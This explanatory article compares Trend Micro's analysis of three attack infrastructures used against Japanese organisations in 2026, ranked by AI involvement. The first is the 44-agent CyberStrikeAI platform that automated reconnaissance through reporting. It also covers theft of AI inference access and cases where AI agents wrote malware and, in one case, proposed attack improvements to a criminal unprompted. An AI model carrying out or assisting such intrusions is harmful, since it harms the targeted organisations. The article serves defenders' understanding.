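# Trend Micro's comparison of three AI-involved attack infrastructures targeting Japan

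## The breaches in Japan and the servers Trend Micro examined

Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* analyses three server environments that attackers used against organisations in Japan. The Tokyo-based security company published it on 23 October 2026. The English version is titled *Not Only ARTEX: The Different Levels AI is Used in Attacks Targeting Japan*. Bakuei Matsukawa and Joseph C. Chen, researchers at TrendAI, the Trend Micro unit that sells security to businesses, wrote the analysis.

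Matsukawa and Chen confirmed that attackers are using AI against Japanese organisations, but found that its role differed widely between environments. Attackers still got in through outdated internet-facing systems and faulty settings, but they can now try more targets at once. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) includes TrendAI's summary that AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce, "but the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

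Trend Micro labelled the three environments Case A (AI-driven), Case B (AI-assisted) and Case C (limited AI assistance), from most to least AI involvement. In Case A, a platform of AI agents named CyberStrikeAI ran the whole attack process, from the first survey of a target to a written report. In Case B, people led the attack, and a language model helped them plan it and build their tools. In Case C, signs of AI appear only in an experienced operator's tools and scripts.

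### The autumn of 2026 and the name ARTEX

The analysis came out while Japanese companies and other organisations were announcing a series of leaks from their web systems. TrendAI counted 607 security incidents that organisations in Japan disclosed between January and September 2026, more than the 594 in all of 2025. But the security researcher Toshio Nawa pointed out in an interview for ＠IT's *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (2026) that disclosures are an imperfect guide to attacks, because some of the announcements concerned older break-ins that had only just come to light, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead several companies to announce a leak.

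Many people already suspected AI when, on 19 October, the Japanese security firm GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ (GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae) produced evidence. In *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), it reported that attackers had used ARTEX, an AI system that carries out penetration tests by itself, against Japanese companies. The American firm CrowdStrike had already reported ARTEX in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Trend Micro published its analysis four days after the Japanese report, and the analysis's title refers to that news. The three environments Trend Micro examined are separate from the published ARTEX attacks but are further examples of AI in attacks on Japan. In two of them, AI played a much smaller part than an autonomous system like ARTEX does.

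A week after Trend Micro published its comparison, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered defenders guidance against intrusions using ARTEX "and similar agentic pentesting frameworks".

### The stages of an intrusion

Trend Micro's ranking of its cases depends on which steps of an intrusion AI carried out. According to The Hacker News, the steps in Case A were, in order, reconnaissance, finding and validating weaknesses, exploitation, command and control, persistence, data theft and an automated report. An imaginary mail-order company with a web shop, a mail server and a gateway through which staff log in from home can illustrate these steps.

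The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out which of the company's machines can be reached from the internet and what software and versions they run. Much of this information is available without contacting the company, through public registers and search engines for internet-connected equipment.

The attacker then looks for a weakness. The web shop may run software with a known flaw for which the maker released a patch long ago. The gateway may still have its factory password. Or somebody may have put a management page on the open internet by mistake. These are among the familiar ways in that Matsukawa and Chen describe, and none requires the attacker to discover anything new about the software.

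A list of suspected weaknesses always contains false alarms. The shop's server might announce an old version number although an administrator has repaired the flaw, or another defence might block access to it. In validation, the attacker probes the real system to see whether it responds as a vulnerable one would. If it does, the attacker has confirmed the weakness, but nobody has necessarily exploited it. Figures on attacks may therefore include organisations that were put through validation but had no real weakness, and others that had one but lost nothing.

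Exploitation is the use of the weakness to make the system do something its owner does not allow, such as run the attacker's program or hand over the contents of a database. Once attackers have a program on the company's server, they usually want to control it remotely, so they set up command and control, a channel between the captured machine and their own server. The captured machine commonly opens the connection and fetches instructions, since many networks block incoming connections from strangers but allow outgoing ones.

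An attacker who gets in this way can lose access when the administrator restarts the server, changes a password or installs the security fix. Persistence means setting up access that survives such events, for instance through an extra user account or a hidden program that starts with the machine. Exfiltration means stealing data, such as customer records, emails or passwords, by copying it to a place the attacker controls.

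Few intrusions follow these stages in order. If a flaw in the web shop lets an attacker read the customer database directly, exploiting the flaw and stealing the data are nearly the same act, and the attacker may not need command and control or persistence. An attacker who wants to move from the mail server to the accounts department has to start again with reconnaissance, this time inside the company's network. The automated report at the end of Case A's sequence is customary in lawful security testing, where the client pays for the written report.

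### Agents, harnesses and penetration testing tools

A language model by itself only produces text. If someone asks a chatbot how to survey a company's machines, it describes the steps, and a person still has to carry them out. An AI agent is a language model that has a goal and a set of tools and takes a series of actions on its own. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then outputs a request, such as to run a scanning program. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to make the next request. This loop continues until the agent finishes the task or reaches a preset limit, or a person intervenes.

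An agent harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, keeps the results and passes them from step to step. It can also divide a large job among several agents, each with its own instructions, as CyberStrikeAI did with 44 agents. Trend Micro classes Case A as an agent-type harness that handles the entire process. When AI assists an attack, a person asks the model for a plan, acts on it and links each step to the next. The main practical difference when AI drives the attack is that a harness links the steps instead.

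A harness is separate from the AI model it uses, and many harnesses work with models from different companies, so identifying the harness is not enough to identify the model behind an attack. In the three cases, CyberStrikeAI is known by name, but the models the attackers used remain unknown.

Automation can also be mistaken for AI. Attackers were running automatic scanners long before language models existed, and a script that tries the same fixed steps on ten thousand addresses uses no AI when it runs, even if a language model helped write it. An AI agent uses a model to choose each step based on the result of the last one. Matsukawa and Chen say the operator in Case C had established habits of automation, but they rank the case lowest for AI involvement.

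CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX are both penetration testing tools. In penetration testing, an organisation hires specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it, so that it can close the gaps before a criminal finds them. The tools work just as well without the owner's permission. CyberStrikeAI is open source, so anybody can obtain and alter its code. ARTEX began similarly. According to the ITmedia journalist 村田 (2026) in *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは*, a Chinese-speaking developer released it for "learning and research". The developer has since stopped offering it, but modified versions are multiplying.

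A penetration testing tool on a server is weak evidence of crime by itself, because a hired tester's machine would have the same tool. Investigators also need other files from the server that show whom the user targeted and what the user did on their systems.

### What the servers held, and the scope of the analysis

Matsukawa and Chen use the term attack infrastructure (攻撃基盤) for the complete server environment from which an attacker runs a series of attacks. The three they analysed held many files, including reconnaissance and attack tools, scripts, target lists, results, logs and command histories. The servers were exposed, meaning their operators had left them open to the internet and outsiders could read their contents.

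Each kind of file provides different evidence. A target list names the organisations the attacker meant to look at, though the attacker may never have done so. Results record what the tools returned when they ran against a particular system. A command history records the instructions a person or program entered on a machine, and researchers can use it with the dates in the logs to reconstruct the order of the work. Scripts are short programs for a particular task, and they can contain traces of how they were written, including signs that a language model was used. Trend Micro's judgement about Case C depends on such traces in scripts, whereas in Case A it found the agent platform itself.

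The environments ranged from workspaces where skilled operators did most of the work by hand to an agent platform that automated the entire workflow, including command and control.

Each case is an attack infrastructure, so it covers more than a single break-in. Trend Micro estimates that the operator of Case C alone ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026, and Case A involved checks on many organisations within a short part of October. The Hacker News's description of the cases as "three cyber attacks" is therefore loose. Trend Micro compares three ways of working, each of which an operator applied to multiple targets.

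The analysis has other limits too. Its evidence comes from the attackers' side, so it is better for establishing what they planned and how they divided the work between people and software than what a given organisation lost, which would require that organisation's own logs. Three environments also cannot show how common AI is in attacks on Japan. Researchers could study only environments they were able to find and read, and operators who secure their servers properly are more likely to be missed. For the same reason, the analysis does not explain the autumn's disclosures as a whole, and it is also separate from the ARTEX attacks.

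Nothing so far indicates that the three cases share an operator, so the differences between them may not be steps in one group's progress towards fuller automation. At least two of the cases also involved organisations outside Japan. The Hacker News lists the attacks' reach into other regions as unknown, but it names targets in Taiwan and Hong Kong for Case A. For Case C, it mentions organisations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia on lists that the operator drew up while searching for servers of one particular type. Trend Micro focused on Japan, and it is still unclear how much of each operator's work lay elsewhere.

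## CyberStrikeAI: an attack run by 44 AI agents

CyberStrikeAI, the platform in Case A, was less than a year old when an attacker used it against Japanese organisations in October 2026. A developer known as Ed1s0nZ published the first version on the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 November 2025, according to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. Team Cymru, a security company that monitors internet traffic, investigated the tool in early 2026 after an attacker had used it in a campaign against firewalls around the world. Published accounts of Case A describe the platform's design in more detail than its results, so this earlier history is useful for understanding the case.

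### The tool and its developer

On GitHub, Ed1s0nZ describes CyberStrikeAI, which combines more than 100 security tools, as an "AI-native security testing platform". According to Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source*, the GitHub page advertises that the tools cover "the whole kill chain", meaning every stage of an intrusion from scouting the target to stealing data. An "orchestration engine" assigns tasks, predefined roles set what kind of specialist the model acts as, and a set of skills covers particular kinds of test. Users can follow the work on a dashboard. The platform also supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets language models call outside programs.

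Penetration testers already used tools of this kind one at a time. Much of their skill lies in knowing which tool suits a situation and what its output means. CyberStrikeAI relies on the model for part of that judgement, which is why Beauceron Security believes it lowers the barrier to complex attacks.

Ed1s0nZ works from China and has published other security software, including PrivHunterAI, which uses commercial models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and GPT to look for flaws that let users gain rights they should not have. Based on GitHub activity, Team Cymru assesses that the developer has "some ties to the Chinese government". In December 2025 Ed1s0nZ submitted CyberStrikeAI to a project of Knownsec, a Chinese security firm that reportedly works for China's Ministry of State Security and army. In January 2026 the developer added to their profile an award from China's national vulnerability database,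 which the same ministry oversees. Ed1s0nZ later removed the award from the profile, and Team Cymru suspects this was an attempt to hide the connection.

This is weak evidence of anything beyond professional contact. A researcher in China could share a tool with a local security firm, or win an award for reporting flaws, without working for the ministry. It also does little to identify who ran Case A, since anyone can download the platform. The attacker in the firewall campaign, for example, was a Russian speaker who was after money.

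Team Cymru saw few servers running CyberStrikeAI in the weeks after its release. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, it counted 21 internet addresses running the platform, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong and one in Japan. Team Cymru interprets this as a sharp rise in operational use, but the count may include hired testers and curious programmers as well as attackers.

### The campaign against FortiGate firewalls

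FortiGate is a line of firewalls made by the American company Fortinet. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Amazon's threat researchers had observed a Russian-speaking attacker compromise more than 600 of these devices in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used commercial AI services.

The attacker got in through FortiGate management pages that were open to the internet and accounts with weak passwords and no second check, such as a code from a phone. CJ Moses, the chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, called these "fundamental security gaps that AI helped an unsophisticated actor exploit at scale". Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in the FortiGate software.

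According to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*, the attacker got past the firewall and into several victims' Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages an organisation's user accounts and permissions. The attacker also stole password databases and went after backup systems. Amazon thought this might be preparation for ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment to release it. A victim with working backups has less reason to pay. When the attacker met stronger defences, they gave up and looked for an easier target. The victims seemed to have nothing in common except a FortiGate device that could be reached from the internet.

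Moses compared the operation to "an AI-powered assembly line for cybercrime". Amazon could describe it in such detail because the attacker, like the operators in Trend Micro's three cases, had left a server open. Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) reports that the server held AI-generated attack plans, the source code of custom tools and the configurations of victims' devices.

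Team Cymru then connected the campaign to CyberStrikeAI through an internet address that Amazon had shared from the attacker's infrastructure. Team Cymru found in its scanning data that a service at that address identified itself as CyberStrikeAI. Its traffic records also showed the address communicating with a FortiGate device.

The attacker is known only to have had CyberStrikeAI running on a machine that was in contact with at least one target, although The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that the attacker had used it "to execute the attacks". The evidence does not show how many of the 600 break-ins involved the platform, or which steps it carried out. Team Cymru last saw CyberStrikeAI at the address on 30 January, and the campaign continued for almost three more weeks. The attacker also had custom tools and other AI services, and may have used them for much of the campaign.

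### How a target passes through the platform

In Case A, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents. *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), an article in the Japanese technology publication TECH+, lists the same automated stages as The Hacker News, from reconnaissance to the written report, except command and control.

Neither account describes what each of the 44 agents did. Many agents can share one underlying model, so the number of agents is a measure of how finely the operator or the software divided the job. A system with 44 agents is not necessarily more capable than one with ten.

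Dividing the job among agents helps because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a single scan can produce thousands of lines. One agent can read the scan and pass a short list of findings to the next. Separate roles also let the platform give each agent only the tools and instructions it needs.

An attack on the imaginary mail-order company, which has a web shop, a mail server and a gateway for staff, might start when the platform receives the company's web address. The orchestration engine passes the address to reconnaissance agents, which run scanning tools and turn the output into a list of machines, software and version numbers. Other agents compare the list with known flaws and common configuration mistakes. They might conclude that the web shop runs an outdated program and that the gateway may still have its factory password.

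Validation agents then test both suspicions against the real systems. If the web shop turned out to have been fixed but the gateway responded as a vulnerable one would, the platform would drop the first finding and keep the second, along with a record of the gateway's response. This check matters more in a chain of agents than in manual work, because language models sometimes produce false statements that sound certain, and later agents would otherwise build on them.

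If the attack continued, another agent would use the weakness to get in and install a small program on the machine. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, has described how this worked in a different CyberStrikeAI attack. According to the summary of its findings in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026), the language model ran on the attacker's command-and-control server, where it planned each step and generated the commands. The program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received. An investigator who examined only that machine could easily miss AI's role in the attack.

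The platform would then try to keep its access, copy out data and write a report. The report's index of evidence would link findings, such as the factory password on the gateway, to the records that support them. Professional testers need this index so that clients can check their conclusions. An attacker can use the same report to decide which targets are worth more effort.

### The 19 organisations

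Trend Micro counted at least 19 identifiable organisations that the platform in Case A put through validation, at least 16 of them in Japan. The activity was concentrated in a short period in October 2026. Each organisation had a report in the same format and an index of evidence. Matsukawa and Chen concluded that these were "outputs of a structured process run by the platform", not notes an operator had compiled along the way.

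The main evidence that AI was involved is the presence of CyberStrikeAI and its 44 agents in the server environment. The matching reports would not be enough to show this, since conventional scanners also produce standard reports. But they add evidence that someone had run the platform against real targets, not just installed it as an experiment and left it alone.

All these figures are minimums. The word "identifiable" suggests that the researchers counted only organisations they could name, and a server's address does not always reveal its owner. The published figures also do not show how many organisations the platform surveyed before validation, or how many of the 19 had a real weakness.

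The Hacker News does not specify whether the operator's targets in Taiwan and Hong Kong are part of the group of 19 or additional to it. About three organisations in that group could be outside Japan.

Nineteen is a small number for an automated attack. The FortiGate attacker compromised more than 600 devices in under six weeks, and TrendAI stresses in its summary of the three cases that attackers can now try thousands of entry points at once. The figures for Case A do not show work on that scale. One possible reason is that agents spend longer on each target than a scanner does, because they read results and try different approaches. Trend Micro's researchers may also have seen only the first weeks of the operation, since the company published on 23 October. The figures are better evidence of how uniformly the platform treated each target than of how many targets it could handle.

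### What the platform could do and what it did

The attacker in Case A set up the platform so that AI would automate hacking operations from reconnaissance to data theft. Headlines about the case are accurate about this setup, but they don't mean that any of the 19 organisations went through every stage.

The reports are direct evidence of validation and reporting. Reconnaissance must also have taken place in some form, since the platform had to find a suspected weakness before it could check it. As for the later stages, neither The Hacker News nor TECH+ reports a confirmed break-in or any stolen data in Case A. The Hacker News does report stolen data in Case B, so it would probably have mentioned a similar finding in Case A, the case in its headline. The absence of such a report does not prove that every target in Case A was safe, however, because the files on an attacker's server can be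 incomplete.

The same caution applies to the Japanese forms and fake login pages. A fake login page imitates a real one and records the passwords people type into it. TECH+ and The Hacker News both report that the attack infrastructure could generate such pages, but neither says that the attacker put one online or that anyone entered a password.

The function suggests that the operator had prepared for Japanese targets in particular. Clumsy Japanese used to give away many foreign fraud attempts, but a language model can write fluent text for an operator who does not know the language. A fake page can also work against an organisation that has updated all its software, because people may still type their passwords into a convincing imitation of its login screen. The attacker has to bring people to the page, however, for example through an email, and the accounts of Case A mention no such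 messages.

On 2 November 2026, Kaspersky published better evidence that CyberStrikeAI can carry out the later stages, from attacks on educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. Zorz recounts that the attackers got in manually through a compromised database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed the agent, it took two minutes to secure its access and survey the machine, then about five hours to map the institution's network.

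A few days later the agent moved to other machines, collected passwords from several of them and exported a database, all in less than an hour. Capturing domain administrator accounts, which control the user accounts and computers across an organisation's network, took three to four days from the agent's installation.

Kaspersky's findings make it plausible that the platform in Case A could have stolen data if it had found a way in. Kaspersky found that people made the first break-in by hand and the AI took over inside the network, whereas most of the agents' observed work in Case A was outside, checking for a way in. No published attack yet shows CyberStrikeAI taking a target from the first survey to stolen data without human help, although its developer and the design of Case A both provide for it.

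### What was left for a person to do

Trend Micro labels Case A "AI-driven", and TrendAI's *Deep Research* page summarises it as automation of the whole process. The Hacker News used stronger wording in its article description, which refers to "autonomous and AI-assisted attacks". An automated process runs without someone carrying out each step, but "autonomous" can also imply that the system sets its own aims or that nobody supervises it.

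Before the 44 agents could start, someone had to obtain a server, install CyberStrikeAI on it, and connect it to a language model, either through an account with an AI company or by running a model on their own equipment. This setup takes some technical knowledge, but far less than carrying out every stage of an intrusion by hand.

The accounts of Case A do not explain how the 19 organisations were chosen. The operator may have entered each name, or may have given the agents a broad instruction to look for vulnerable systems in Japan, which would have left much more of the choice to the software. In either case, the focus on Japan and the pages prepared in Japanese suggest that a person decided where to attack.

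The results are also of little use until somebody acts on them. An operator who has confirmed a weakness can sell details of it to another criminal, use it to steal data, or ignore it. The standard reports would make it easy to compare organisations and choose among them. The platform could have made some of these choices itself if it was set to continue straight into exploitation, but nothing published about Case A shows whether the operator allowed that.

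How much the operator intervened during the run is the hardest part to judge, because a report in a fixed format looks the same whether the agents worked alone throughout or paused for approval before each risky step. Evidence from similar attacks suggests that people stay involved. Zorz writes that in the Kaspersky campaign a human picked the targets and set the goals, while the model selected the commands to run. In attacks with ARTEX, a comparable tool, recovered transcripts show the operator intervening at decision points.

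"Automated" is therefore the safer word for Case A. The agents could choose tools, interpret results and pass work to one another, which goes well beyond a fixed script. "Autonomous" would be fair for a stretch of that work if the logs showed that nobody intervened between the choice of a target and the finished report. Timing can help settle whether a person was involved. In the Kaspersky campaign, the attackers' control server restarted mostly during business hours, which suggests that someone working regular hours was managing it.

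## Two attacks led by people, with AI planning or writing tools

In the other two cases, people led the attacks and used AI for support. The Case B campaign lasted 24 days in August and September 2026, according to The Hacker News.

### Planning and tool-making in Case B

A language model can speed up this work. Suppose attackers have surveyed the imaginary mail-order company and listed its machines and the software on each. Without AI, they would have to read up on every product they did not know before planning the next step. The model can go through the list and suggest which machine to try first. If the attackers then need a small program, for example to sort thousands of scan results by product, they can describe it and get a draft within a minute or so. When the draft fails, they can show the model the error message and ask for a correction.

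Acting on each suggestion by hand is slower than letting agents pass work to one another, as in Case A. But a person can reject bad suggestions and may have knowledge the model lacks, such as which kinds of data will sell.

The Hacker News does not specify which files on the server showed that people led Case B. Command histories and logs would be the best evidence, because researchers can use them to compare what a model proposed with what somebody then ran, and when. A model's plan is weaker evidence, since the attackers may never have followed it.

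The contents of the infrastructure indicate that the attackers were looking for AI workflow platforms and inference services, as well as more ordinary targets.

### AI computing power as something to steal

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Large models need expensive specialised chips for this, so many organisations send their requests to an inference service, which runs the model on its own computers and usually charges by the amount of text it processes. Others buy or rent the chips and run a model themselves. The attackers in Case B wanted large amounts of inference capacity at low cost.

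An AI workflow platform connects models to an organisation's data and other software. The mail-order company might use one to read customers' emails, look up their orders in a database and have a model draft the replies. The platform needs passwords for the mail server and the database, and a key to the inference service, which is a long password that identifies the account to charge.

An attacker who breaks into the platform can copy the key and send requests to the inference service from anywhere, at the company's expense. If the company runs a model on its own chips, the attacker may be able to use those chips directly. Some organisations have an AI gateway, a server that passes requests from many users or programs to several inference services. If its settings are faulty, the gateway may accept requests from strangers, so the attacker does not need to steal a key.

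This kind of theft is profitable because the victim pays for the inference. If the mail-order company normally spends $200 a day on its inference service and a thief with its key adds requests worth $2,000 a day, the thief could sell that access for $500 a day, a quarter of the normal price. Nearly all of that would be profit, because the thief only has to find and copy the key. The access lasts until the company notices the bill or reaches a spending limit, so a thief who wants a steady supply has to keep finding new victims.

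Attackers who use AI themselves have another reason to steal access to it. An agent sends the model a new request for each action, so an attack on many targets can use a lot of paid capacity. Stolen access may also make the attackers harder to stop. An AI company that notices someone using its model for hacking can close the account, but if the account belongs to a victim, its billing details will not identify the attacker. If the attacker runs a model on a victim's chips, the company that made the model may not detect it. The Hacker News does not report whether the attackers in Case B obtained any capacity, or whether they meant to use it themselves or sell it.

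Other people were already searching for open AI systems before Case B. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, observed a search that began on 28 December 2025 and came from two internet addresses. Over eleven days, the searchers opened 80,469 sessions and probed more than 70 addresses at which language models accept requests. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions*, the apparent aim was to find badly configured proxy servers, which could give outsiders access to commercial AI services. To avoid attention, the searchers used harmless questions such as "How many states are there in the United States?" Any reply would show that a server was answering strangers. Some of the sessions may have found nothing usable.

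Microsoft (2026) described actual attacks on AI systems in August, the month Case B began. The targets were a LiteLLM gateway, a workflow environment named Kestra, and RAGFlow, a platform that lets a model search an organisation's documents. The attackers got in by different routes, but they all wanted to steal credentials, keep their access and make money from the victims' computers. Nothing published links these attacks to Case B, but they show that other attackers also saw AI systems as a source of income. Compromised computers can also earn money in ways unrelated to AI, such as mining cryptocurrency.

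According to TrendAI, such platforms are easy targets because organisations set them up quickly, leave permissive default settings in place and give them credentials and model keys. The teams running them tend to pay more attention to the safety of the model than to the security of the server. The platforms are also designed to run instructions that users write, so an attacker who reaches one may be able to run a program without exploiting any flaw. Many run with full administrator rights, which the attacker's program then inherits. TrendAI says operators of botnets, which are networks of captured computers, now scan for these platforms and treat them as "ready-made compute".

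In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 vulnerabilities in AI-related software that became public in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. Nearly half of those with a severity score were in the two most serious categories. Some of the increase may reflect growth in the amount of AI software and in the number of people examining it. But the researchers also found many AI servers that were open to the internet, ran outdated software and lacked proper security controls, the same weaknesses attackers look for in older systems.

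### The break-in at the geographic information server

One of the intrusions in Case B had no obvious connection with AI computing. The attackers targeted a server running a geographic information system (GIS), software that links maps to data about the places on them. A water company, for example, might use a GIS to find its pipes.

The server was open to the internet and still had its default username and password. These are often the same for every copy of a product, and anyone can look them up in the manual, so an attacker can log in without exploiting a software flaw. The login may look like an administrator's in the server's log.

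The attackers stole cadastral records, commercial records, Windows credentials and email data. Cadastral records describe plots of land, including their boundaries and usually their owners. An attacker might sell these records or use them to make a fraud more convincing. The Windows credentials are probably the most useful of the stolen data for a further attack, because they may let an attacker log in to other machines in the organisation.

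Email is a less obvious thing to steal from a map server. The server may have stored some messages, or the attackers may have used the stolen Windows credentials to reach a separate mail system. The Hacker News does not explain how they got the email, or name the organisation or its country.

Land records would be of little use to attackers who wanted AI capacity. The Hacker News writes that the campaign was "also" designed to target AI systems, so ordinary data theft may have been another aim. Alternatively, the attackers may have found the server while looking for something else and taken what was there.

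This is the only data theft that The Hacker News reports in any of the three cases. A language model could have helped the attackers find the server, identify the unfamiliar software or sort the stolen files, but they did not need one to log in with the default password. The owner could have prevented that login by changing the password.

### Case C: six campaigns against edge devices and WebLogic servers

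The operator in Case C was active for much longer. In at least six campaigns between January and October 2026, they attacked edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. The devices came from four makers. Cisco is best known for routers and firewalls, and Citrix for gateways that let staff work from home. F5 makes equipment that shares incoming traffic among servers, and Yamaha makes routers that are common in small and medium-sized Japanese offices. Targeting Yamaha devices suggests that the operator had prepared for targets in Japan, as the Japanese login pages do in Case A.

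An edge device must be reachable from the internet to work. It often cannot run the security programs that monitor ordinary computers, and administrators have a reason to delay updates because installing one may cut off everyone's connection for a while. TrendAI has found that edge devices give attackers a cheaper and faster way into a network, and a place from which to steal credentials and intercept traffic. That finding concerned state espionage, but criminals gain the same advantages. The Hacker News does not report whom the operator in Case C worked for, if anyone.

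The operator got in through published vulnerabilities, management functions and credentials in configuration files. A published vulnerability is a flaw that the maker or a researcher has announced, usually along with a patch. Attackers also learn about the flaw from the announcement, and can keep using it against any organisation that has not installed the patch.

Management functions are the pages and commands that administrators use to change a device's settings, often remotely. They are dangerous when strangers can reach them, because anyone who gets in has an administrator's powers. The attacker who compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls early in the year got in through these pages.

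A device's configuration file stores its settings, which can include usernames and passwords for other systems. An attacker who obtains the file from one device may therefore gain access to several more. Attackers can also combine different ways in. For example, they may be able to download the configuration file from an exposed management page, then use a password in it to log in to the company's network as a remote employee would.

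To use these entry points, the operator needed to know four vendors' products well, keep up with newly announced flaws and find organisations that had been slow to respond.

The operator also attacked servers running WebLogic, Oracle's software for large business applications. Some organisations leave their WebLogic servers open to the internet, although these are not edge devices. WebLogic applications often connect to databases, so a break-in can bring an attacker close to valuable records. The operator's lists with organisations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia were lists of WebLogic servers.

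The Hacker News describes these attacks as opportunistic. An opportunistic attacker starts with a weakness in a product and targets whoever has that product exposed, rather than choosing an organisation first. The five countries on the lists may therefore reflect where the operator's searches found WebLogic more than any particular interest in those countries.

### What AI added to the work of an experienced operator

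The Hacker News reports that the attackers in Case C used AI only to develop tools and scripts, but it does not describe the traces Trend Micro based its label on.

Another Trend Micro investigation, into two AI-aided campaigns against organisations in Latin America, gives examples of such traces. According to daily.dev's summary of the findings, backdoors written by AI, which give an attacker a hidden way to return, contained explanatory comments and emoji. Comments are notes that help people understand a program's code and that the computer ignores. Someone writing a short script for their own use may not explain each step, whereas language models often do so without being asked. These signs are suggestive, but careful programmers also write comments, and anyone can delete them.

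A model could have written most of the scripts in Case C without making any decisions during an attack. If a device responds unexpectedly, a finished script stops or records an error, and the operator has to work out what happened.

An experienced operator could still save a lot of time by having a model write scripts. The four makers' devices have different login pages, commands and file formats, so a script for a Cisco router will generally not work on a Yamaha one. Rewriting it is routine work for a programmer, but a language model can often produce a usable version in minutes. New code can also be harder to detect, because security software often recognises well-known attack tools by characteristic patterns. The attackers in Latin America reduced their risk of detection by having AI agents generate new scripts as they went along.

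Other skilled groups have begun to use AI for similar purposes. TrendAI first documented China-aligned attackers building generative AI into several stages of their work in the first half of 2026. Two of the three attackers were groups it calls Earth Krahang and Earth Naga, and it could not identify the third. Their uses of AI ranged from improving exploit scripts and writing malware to running agents that moved through a victim's network and collected passwords on their own. TrendAI believes these attackers are still experimenting.

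TECH+ reports that Cases A, B and C also share a Chinese-language element. This does not connect any of them to the groups TrendAI named, because many unrelated attackers work in Chinese and people can use Chinese-language software without speaking the language.

The operator in Case C already had skills that AI is supposed to give less capable attackers. Matsukawa and Chen write, "The operator was experienced, with established practices for automation and evidence management." Automation here typically means scripts that check a long list of addresses and save the results, so one person can cover far more devices than they could by hand. A model may have written some of the operator's scripts, so it is hard to fully separate the operator's own skill from the help they received.

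Evidence management means keeping an orderly record of which device the operator checked, when, and what response confirmed a weakness. Such records are useful to someone who runs six campaigns in ten months. When a maker announces a new flaw, the operator can look up which organisations have the product and go straight to them. The operator can also prove that access works when selling it to another criminal. In Case A, the platform automatically compiled an index of evidence for each organisation. The operator in Case C kept similarly orderly records out of habit, so tidy records on an attacker's server are not a reliable sign of AI.

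## How the three differ, and how firmly the evidence supports the ranking

The details in this table come from The Hacker News. "Not reported" means only that its account is silent on the point.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro's label | AI-driven | AI-assisted | Limited AI assistance |
| Dates | A short period in October 2026 | 24 days in August and September 2026 | At least six campaigns, January to October 2026 |
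| Who decided | Division between operator and platform not reported | People | An experienced operator |
| Stages AI covered | All of them by design; the reports are evidence of validation and reporting | Help with planning and tool-making | Help with writing tools and scripts |
| Ways in | Not reported | Default username and password, in the one intrusion described | Published vulnerabilities, management functions, credentials in configuration files |
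| Targets | At least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan | AI workflow platforms and inference services; a geographic information server | Edge devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha; WebLogic servers |
| Confirmed results | Validation activity; no break-in reported | Theft of land and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data | Attacks on VPN devices and WebLogic servers; no theft reported |

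### Two measures of autonomy

The terms "autonomous" and "AI-assisted" conflate how many stages of an attack AI carried out with who chose the targets and aims. An attacker could hand every stage to a platform but still pick each victim, or let a model choose the victims and then do all the break-ins by hand.

The platform in Case A provided for every stage of an attack, while people used the models in Cases B and C to help them prepare.

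The three cases differ much less in who chose the targets and aims. People led Case B, and the operator in Case C picked the products to attack. A person probably chose Japan in Case A too, although the agents may have found some of the organisations themselves. There is no evidence in any of the cases that AI set the purpose of the attack. Trend Micro's ranking therefore reflects how much of the work AI did, and "AI-driven" does not mean that software decided to attack Japan.

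Better records exist for an attacker outside this group, a Russian speaker known as bandcampro. Trend Micro's *侵害までわずか6分* ("Just six minutes to a breach") analyses more than 200 session logs that bandcampro left behind from Gemini CLI, a Google tool for instructing an AI model from a command line. The logs run from 19 March to 21 April 2026. The attacker did only 11% of the work. They explained what they wanted in everyday Russian, and the AI designed, wrote, installed and debugged the system that controlled a small botnet.

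The attacker kept control of the aims, which included cracking passwords, breaking into businesses that used the website software WordPress, and planning telephone frauds against older people in the United States and Canada. But the AI proposed improvements 59 times without being asked, and when an attacker accepts such a proposal, it is harder to say who chose the methods. The Hacker News gives no comparable figures for the three cases in Japan, so nobody can say whether the operator of Case A did 2%, 11% or 40% of the work.

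Counting stages can also hide how much AI does within a single stage. Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026) describes an attacker whom the British security company discovered inside a customer's network in May 2026. About 12 AI agents, working through a commercial coding assistant, wrote malware and tested it against security products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Each agent had its own virtual machine for testing. They produced around 80 modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, which they refined over repeated attempts. Trend Micro's scheme would probably place this attacker near Case C because the agents only made tools, even though they did far more than a chatbot that drafts an occasional script.

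### Whether more AI meant more harm

Reported harm did not rise with AI involvement across the three cases. Case A involved AI the most, but the only reported theft was in Case B, where people led. The attacker Sophos found also went on to steal data and deploy ransomware, using the tools the agents had made.

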